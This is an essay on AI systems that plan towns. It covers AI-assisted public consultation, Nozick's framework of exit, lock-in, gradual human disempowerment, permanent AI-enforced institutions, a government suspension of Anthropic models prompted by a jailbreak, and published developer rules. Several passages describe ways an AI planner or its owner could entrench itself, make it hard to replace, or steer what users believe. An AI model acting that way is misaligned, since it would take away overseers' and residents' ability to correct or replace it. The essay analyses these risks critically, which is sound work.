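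In 2017 the Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition without public input or the city council's approval. Campaigners spent years opposing it. At a hearing in 2020 one of them, Tawana Petty, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council voted to extend the contract. In 2021 it passed an ordinance that requires a hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police themselves define.

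Oakland, California, did better. Its city council must consider a privacy commission's advice and find that the benefits outweigh the costs before it can approve surveillance equipment. Pandey and Saxena credit four features: the law established the power to refuse before any consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify the equipment, and it had to report every year. But the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents from it.

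The three-step argument explains Allegheny better than Detroit, because Detroit's councillors heard the objection before outvoting it. One of them said that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena would answer that the council treated a charge of racism as just another preference about policing. But that would be a fault in how councillors responded, which a better form wouldn't have changed. The three cases are also all American and were chosen because they differed, so they can't show how common the trap is.

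Pandey and Saxena say they would be refuted by a single consultation that gave a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that comes fairly close. American patients and doctors challenged the system for allocating donated kidneys, partly because it seemed unfair to older people. After many rounds of consultation, a new formula took ten factors into account, and patient groups and doctors widely praised it. But the process lasted 20 years, concerned a formula rather than modern AI, and involved people who were much better organised than most towns' residents.

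### Deliberation with AI's help

AI could make consultation much faster. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The machine uses these predictions in a simulated election to select the best drafts. The group votes on those drafts and criticises the winning statement. The machine then revises it, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

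*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators. Tessler and colleagues report that groups also ended up less divided, and that the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight than their share of the group. This is a good use of prediction, because the forecast only narrows the options and people still vote. But the statements were not binding, and people may agree more easily when agreement has no consequences. Amina and Karl could both endorse a sentence about valuing services and greenery and still disagree about which street to build.

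In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. When it judges that it knows enough, it joins discussions, writes an opinion in each and ranks the proposed statements. Users may not know about most of these discussions. They can edit or withdraw anything, and a weekly email shows them a recent action that might misrepresent them. Whatever they leave alone stands, so the system relies largely on tacit consent.

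Agents' opinions were more alike when they wrote from their notes (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than when they had first interviewed their users on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, and longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who really agree will also sound similar. Still, Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own views were partly replacing the users'. If so, a user who never opened the email would be endorsing opinions that weren't hers.

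Local governments have started to use AI in real consultations. In 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, asked people in and around Bowling Green what they wanted the area to become over the next 25 years. County News counted 7,890 participants and 3,940 distinct ideas, and PBS reported more than a million votes on those ideas in 33 days. The county's leader, Doug Gorman, told PBS that an ordinary public meeting might attract 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. An AI tool from Jigsaw, a part of Google, organised the results in minutes. Officials still made the decisions, but residents influenced the agenda. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that the county asked the federal government for money to redevelop the riverfront because so many people wanted it, while officials were still writing the 25-year plan.

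Camden's consultation on social care ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and involved more than 1,500 residents. One platform could predict how people would vote on answers they had never seen, much like the planner that forecast the main street vote. The council decided not to use the predictions because the provider hadn't resolved its technical questions. Another platform was supposed to let the panel run its own discussions, but it still needed human facilitators, and the panel went back to Zoom. Thirty residents agreed on a list of expectations for the council, the government and others, with 83% to 97% support for each part. All thirty felt that the process had taken their views into account.

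Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) then presented the results to the council's cabinet, asking it to note them but not to make a formal decision on them. The council promised to use the findings in a strategy due in 2027 and to report back to participants. Camden Council's longer report of the same title shows that the panel's top-ranked idea for action was for the council to provide more care itself instead of buying it from companies, but no heading in the final list of expectations mentions this. Pandey and Saxena would predict this omission, but the panel had ranked 71 ideas in short, hurried rounds, and its members voted for the final list themselves.

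Feeling heard can also increase when people have gained no power. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested an AI tool on 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle. The tool finds and displays what people have said at city council meetings. After using it, 74% of participants could correctly answer a question about how council meetings work, up from 53%. The share who agreed that local government hears their own voice rose from 28% to 46%, although they had only read other people's comments. A town could therefore score well on a survey about feeling heard without changing a plan. Counting how often residents' objections stop or alter a plan would be a better measure.

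### Nozick's alternative to a single design

Even a binding vote leaves the losing side living with other people's choice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that they should be able to live somewhere else. He lists about three dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Henry Ford and the Buddha, and thinks that no one kind of society could be best for them all. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities of many kinds. A community could ban things that the wider society permits, because its members chose it and can leave.

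Nozick's second argument is that even if one society would be best for everybody, people and their relationships are too complicated for anyone to work out in advance what it is. He distinguishes design devices, which construct one thing from a description, from filter devices, which start with many candidates and remove those that fail a test. A filter device can produce something that nobody knew enough to design, but its results depend on how good the candidates are and what the test selects for. In Nozick's framework, people do the filtering by leaving communities they dislike.

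An AI system could design communities within this framework, since Nozick accepts designs that aren't imposed on people. It could propose a hundred candidates for the filter, such as a town without cars or one where neighbours share a kitchen. But this would help only if the proposals really differed, and language models tend to produce variations on the same idea. Building a town also costs far more than drawing one, so people would get to try very few of the proposals.

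The filter has another weakness, which is that it selects communities that people don't leave, and people may stay somewhere bad because leaving is expensive. Suppose a resident values her present life at $s$ and the best life she could have elsewhere at $a$, and moving would cost her $c$, all in the same units. She leaves only if

$$a - c > s.$$

If moving would cost a resident the equivalent of $20,000, her town can become $20,000 worse for her than the best alternative before she leaves. The threat of losing residents therefore protects them only when leaving is easy. It also protects some better than others, because a planner that tried to keep its residents would have most reason to please those who could easily move. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and a community then loses the people most likely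 to have complained effectively.

### What leaving requires

Leaving takes money, among other things, and can become much harder when one planner arranges everything. Most people can change jobs without moving house, or move across town without changing their children's school. If the same system provides the home, the job and the school, a family that rejects one of them may lose all three. A town could make leaving easier by keeping the three separate, or by setting aside money for anyone who wants to go. The Addis Ababa lottery helped in a similar way by letting winners rent out their flats.

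People who leave also need somewhere to go. Nozick gives everyone a right to leave, but no community has to admit them. Alexander complains that in the San Francisco Bay Area, consulting the neighbours usually means nobody builds anything, so homes are scarce and expensive. He welcomed a bill that would have removed the neighbours' say over some housing. Giving residents more power can therefore make it harder for others to leave, because one town's power to refuse new homes can trap people in another. Having many towns to choose from won't help much either if one AI system runs them all and someone wants to escape how that system treats people.

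Some losses are hard to compensate with money. A woman who leaves can't take her neighbours with her, as the lottery winners in Ahmedabad found when they moved. A planner could make it easier for groups of friends to move together, but everyone in the group would have to want to go.

Residents must also know how else they could live, and Nozick recognised that communities might try to keep their members ignorant of this. An AI adviser could describe many towns to anyone who asked, but people shouldn't have to rely on the system that runs their own town for an honest description of its rivals. People learn much of what matters about a place only by living there, so towns could also arrange exchanges that let a family spend a month elsewhere before deciding whether to move.

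Children are the hardest case, because they didn't choose the community and can't leave on their own. Nozick thought they should somehow learn about the alternatives, but saw that their parents' community might object. The US Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in 1972, when it allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the court had not found out what most of the children themselves wanted. An AI planner that designed both a town's work and its schooling could teach children what the town needed and little that would be useful elsewhere, so they would be legally free to leave at eighteen but badly prepared to do so. A town that relies on the freedom to leave to protect its residents therefore has to let somebody other than its planner check what the schools teach.

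## Whether a designed way of life could be undone, and who would control it

A family that leaves an AI-planned town solves its own problem. The families who stay may want to replace the planner or bring back an older arrangement, but by then the change may take more money and effort than almost anyone is willing to spend. This is called lock-in, and it can happen even if the planner does its job well.

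### How a town could lose the way back

Suppose a town hires an AI planner to run its housing, school places, buses and work shifts, and the council can cancel the contract with a year's notice. At first the council could realistically do so, because the forty officials who used to do the work still live nearby and remember how.

The town would lose its skills first. If five of the forty retire or move away each year and the town trains no replacements, none are left after eight years. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the decline can begin before AI can do a job, because people won't spend years training for work they expect a machine to take over. Skills can also fade in people who still have the job. At four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found growths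 in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the centres adopted it (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

Meanwhile, the town's records come to depend on the planner. Any clerk could read the old housing list, but the planner works from thousands of interviews, forecasts and promises to particular households, stored in whatever form suits it. Other institutions also adjust their routines. The clinic sets its hours by the planner's bus forecasts, and employers stop drawing up their own rotas, so replacing the planner means everybody has to change at once. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) notes that lock-in often comes less from a technology being better than from sunk costs, organisational habits, and the need to fit in with what others are doing.

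The residents change too. If 5% of the adults die or move away each year and newcomers replace them, after fourteen years fewer than half of the adults will have lived in the town without the planner, and the rest can't easily say what they are missing.

Finally, the planner and its owner gain influence over any decision to replace them. A councillor who proposes a change needs to know its cost, and only the planner has the figures. An honest answer could still favour keeping the planner, because it would compare the options on the things the planner already measures. The owner has a stronger motive to keep the planner in place, and can offer a discount or warn voters about disruption. Jedlička suggests that people whose jobs depend on AI could form a political bloc to defend it, though he finds it equally plausible that people who lose out would organise against it.

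All this can happen without anybody making a foolish decision, since renewing the planner's contract may look sensible every time. Suppose a better arrangement would be worth $1 million a year to the town, and councillors look ten years ahead, so they would pay up to $10 million for it. If replacing the planner costs $4 million at the start and $1 million more each year after that, the change is worthwhile for about the first six years but not later.

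### What lay outside the failed towns

The famous planned settlements were often easier to escape or alter than they looked. Brasília's squatters, the Tanzanian farmers who ran away and the women who left the Ahmedabad colony all relied on things the planners hadn't redesigned, such as farming skills, family ties and ordinary housing elsewhere. Even the Tanzanian government could import maize, because its resettlement program hadn't disrupted farming in other countries. None of this restored the burned houses or the lost years, but people could still draw on the parts of the world that the plans hadn't changed.

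How easily a design can be undone therefore depends greatly on how widely it is used. If officials in one town forget how to allocate school places, the town can hire someone from the next town who still knows. If every town in the country uses the same planner, there may be nobody like that to hire, even if the planner's designs are good. A badly designed town could be easier to fix, when other towns do things differently, than a well-designed system used everywhere.

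But scale alone doesn't cause lock-in. The United States had more than twenty railway gauges before its Civil War, and Jedlička credits the Union's victory with helping one of them become the standard. In 1886 crews in the South moved a rail on about 11,500 miles of track over two days to bring their lines close to that standard. The South could change so fast because its workers knew how to move a rail and could see from the northern lines that the result would work. Changing back would have been far harder, since any railway that left the standard would have cut itself off from the others.

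The design of a way of life affects whether people keep their skills and whether they can change one part of it at a time. Separate systems for housing, work and schools are easier to replace than a single system that runs all three, even in a small town.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, governments rely on taxes from workers, and armies consist of citizens who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is much of the reason the systems serve people well, and that we overlook it because it has always been there.

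If AI does most of the work, the need for human workers disappears. People could then lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. People could even grow richer for a time as this happens.

The obvious remedy is for a government to tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the government for income, and it would no longer need money from them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments get their money from oil or similar sources and so have less reason to listen to the public.

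This argument fits the history of planned settlements quite well, because Tanzania's farmers and Brasília's squatters had some leverage while governments needed their crops or votes. A planner with machines to build its houses and work its fields would have no such reason to bargain with residents, even if it knew exactly what they wanted.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes things worse, and treat people almost as onlookers. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the textile workers who broke machines in England in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so Jedlička doubts that they would all lose control together, which the phrase "global and permanent" implies.

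People probably would resist, but their success would depend on what they could withhold. The writers had leverage because studios needed scripts. If studios could manage without writers, a strike would do them little harm, and Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of loss of leverage. Resistance is likely to work best early, while institutions still need the people who are resisting.

The differences between countries are more reassuring, since a country whose way of life failed could learn from the others and recover with their help. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition between governments pushes them all in the same direction. They argue from reasoning and historical parallels, and don't measure how much influence people have lost so far. The parallel with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions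 that are strong enough beforehand may survive the change.

### Can a population lock in its own mistakes?

People might also lose the ability to notice that an arrangement should change. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen when an AI system learns what its users believe and repeats it back to them.

Suppose 250 residents are each trying to judge how dangerous a street is. Every day, each of them sees some traffic and reports an estimate to the planner, who combines the estimates and announces the result. The residents treat the result as new evidence, although it is partly based on their own reports, and become more confident. The next day they report their more confident estimates, and the planner counts the same evidence again.

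In Qiu and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on trust. Let $n$ be the number of users, $a$ the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and $h$ the weight that each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. The group never settles on the truth if

$$n \times a \times h > 1.$$

With 250 residents, this happens once $a$ and $h$ are both above about 0.063, which is very little trust. Residents keep seeing new traffic, but each day's observations only add to the evidence, while the repetition multiplies what people thought at the start, so everyone ends up certain of a wrong answer. At or below the threshold, the repetition is too weak to do this, and the group eventually reaches the truth.

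The model assumes that people treat what the AI tells them as independent evidence, even though the AI learned it from them. An AI planner could weaken this loop by reporting how much of its estimate came from residents and how much from a traffic counter. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and the AI's other sources of knowledge might prevent lock-in, but they leave open how strong these effects are. They also note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a large population doesn't necessarily cross the threshold.

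They then simulated the process with 100 AI agents that repeatedly consulted an AI authority about contentious questions, such as whether a falling population is good for young people. The authority only summarised the agents' own views. Opinions on all four topics eventually clustered near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the same small language model played every agent and the authority, so the agreement may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

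For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues studied 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. They then checked whether the trend changed when the service switched to a newer version of the model, which OpenAI could have trained on more recent human writing. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Other measures were less clear for one of the three.

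Over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six estimates pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. What people type to a chatbot also doesn't always reflect what they believe. The study is a reason to watch for lost variety in a town that relies on one planner, but it falls far short of showing that any population has locked in a false belief.

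### Could AI make an institution permanent?

Institutions have usually drifted because the people who run them die and their successors read the rules differently. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, could end this drift. Its owners could store exact copies of a system that understood an institution's goals in detail, and check later versions against the original. A town's founders could leave an AI that enforced their wishes a thousand years later, as they would have interpreted them.

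*Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay from the research group Forethought, lists such institutions among the developments that could fix the course of the future, along with a global concentration of power and the settlement of space. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the author's summary for Forethought, calls these developments fairly likely within our lifetimes, though the author isn't very confident that they will happen.

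A guardian whose goals never changed would still need enough power to defeat everyone who wanted to remove it. A guardian of a single town is unlikely to have that much power, because a national government could overrule it. The argument is about AI that arranges a whole society, where nobody outside can step in. Permanence could also protect people, and residents might be glad of a guardian that enforced only their right to leave. But even that rule can have gaps its designers didn't foresee, and a later generation would need some way to fix them.

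### Reasons to expect change to stay possible

Software is much easier to revise than concrete. Brasília can't move its central square, but an AI planner can restore last year's bus timetable overnight. This is an advantage over the old planners, and it may be decisive for things like timetables. It helps less with what the software has displaced, because a town can reinstall an old program in an hour and still not have the forty officials the software replaced.

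Competition should help as well. Cosmos Institute notes that anyone with an internet connection can use a leading model for about $20 a month, though it warns that wide access doesn't give users control. A town with several suppliers to choose from can at least threaten to switch, but the threat is credible only if a rival can take over the town's records. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention laws that require companies to let data move between systems. Such laws would make a town less dependent on one company, though it would still need an AI planner just as much.

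AI could also make arrangements easier to change. It could translate the old planner's records into plain language, explain why the planner made each promise, and train new officials in months. In the earlier example, the cost of replacement might then fall each year instead of rising. This is perhaps the best reply to the fear of lock-in, because it applies to skills as well as software. But it depends on someone asking for the help while there are still people who can check it. A town could make sure of that by running its services without the planner for one week a year, much as hospitals rehearse for power failures. If the week went badly, the council would learn how dependent the town had become before a crisis occurred.

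### From economic power to political power

Whether a town ever holds such a rehearsal depends on who is in charge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who argue that AI will often make central control more efficient, also discuss what this could do to politics. They describe three ways for economic centralisation to concentrate political power:

- Large companies can spend more on lobbying and do more to decide which issues politicians discuss.
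- The companies that run AI systems increasingly select and summarise what people read, which gives them influence over public debate.
- If AI makes some kinds of learning less rewarding, people may invest less in education, which tends to go with democratic participation.

In an AI-planned town, economic power, control over information and gaps in public knowledge could easily reinforce one another. The owner of the AI planner would be the council's largest contractor, and its system might also answer residents' questions about the next council election. If the schools had stopped teaching how the town's services worked, few voters would be able to challenge those answers.

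Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the lobbying point with research finding that American policy follows the views of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. That evidence predates advanced AI, and they treat the effect on education as an open question. They also think the danger depends less on centralisation than on how well a society can hold power to account. A town that owned its AI planner and could vote out the people who ran it would be in a much better position than one that rented its planner from a monopoly.

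### When somebody else turns it off

A national government can also have power over an AI planner, alongside the company and the council. Anthropic launched the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

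Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards, but it considered the flaws this exposed minor and said that other public models could find them too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

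The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a letter telling one company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has often sent such private letters about computer chips bound for China, but never one this broad.

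Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Bove mentions the risk that the government could still turn off Anthropic's models at any time. Switching to another supplier might not have removed that risk, since DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

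The episode did limited harm to people who relied on AI, because the models were only days old and Anthropic's other models kept working. A town whose planner ran on Fable 5 could probably have gone back to an older model that evening. But if the town had spent ten years building everything around one system, the same letter could have stopped its buses, and nobody might have known how to restart them. Residents of a town outside the United States would have had no vote in choosing the government that sent the letter.

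The power to stop an AI system quickly is also one people would want if a planner became dangerous. In June 2026, a government department and a company held that power. But stopping a planner doesn't undo what it has arranged. People would still live in the homes and work the shifts it had given them, with nobody running the system that connected these arrangements.

### Rules that developers write for their models

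Some AI companies have published rules for how their models should behave, including towards people who want to misuse power. The rules differ mainly in how far a model should go beyond obeying the people in charge of it.

Microsoft puts the most weight on control. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training. The draft fits the company's earlier plans. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* describes a team set up to build very capable systems that stay subordinate to people. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also lists large-scale manipulation of people's behaviour or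 beliefs among the risks the company looks for in its most advanced models. That risk would matter to residents whose tastes a planner might reshape.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, and then those from the person using it. It tells the model not to steer users towards an agenda of its own. In the same document, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to exclude or manipulate people on a large scale, or to erode participation in civic life.

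Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) also puts human oversight first. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it must not undermine legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down. The constitution deals most directly with concentrated power. It notes that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and it asks Claude to refuse to help, as one of those people might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This is meant to replace the check that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. The constitution also asks Claude to be wary of making the world more uniform and to respect existing ways of life.

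Suppose a mayor who controls an AI planner tells it to give the best flats to the streets that voted for her. A rule that the planner must accept human control doesn't help people on the other streets, because the mayor is the human in control. OpenAI's promise about exclusion and Anthropic's rule on illegitimate power both give a model reason to refuse, and a model that followed them would probably do so.

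The mayor could then make a less obvious request, asking the planner to favour streets with high turnout at public meetings because she knows her supporters go to them. She could also replace the planner with a more obedient model, which competition between suppliers makes easier. The planner shouldn't stop her, because a system that resisted replacement would be dangerous in a different way.

Residents also have little say over the rules. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, complains that Anthropic gave no decision-making power to the communities its constitution would affect. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, since it will need correcting. Both have a point, but a company that can easily improve its rules can also easily weaken them. Written rules also don't guarantee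 behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the constitution directly shapes how Claude behaves, but that Claude might not always live up to it.

The rules about control mainly protect whoever operates the planner, though they also protect residents from a system that nobody can stop. The rules about power and pluralism give residents some further protection, but residents can't enforce them. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that deploy it and its users. It is supposed to consider other people's interests but doesn't have to follow their instructions, and a resident whose life the planner arranges may well be one of those people.

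A town could give its residents more power than this without waiting for a developer. It could write into the planner's contract that a petition from a tenth of the adults suspends the planner until residents have voted. It could also pay enough staff to keep the buses running during the suspension.
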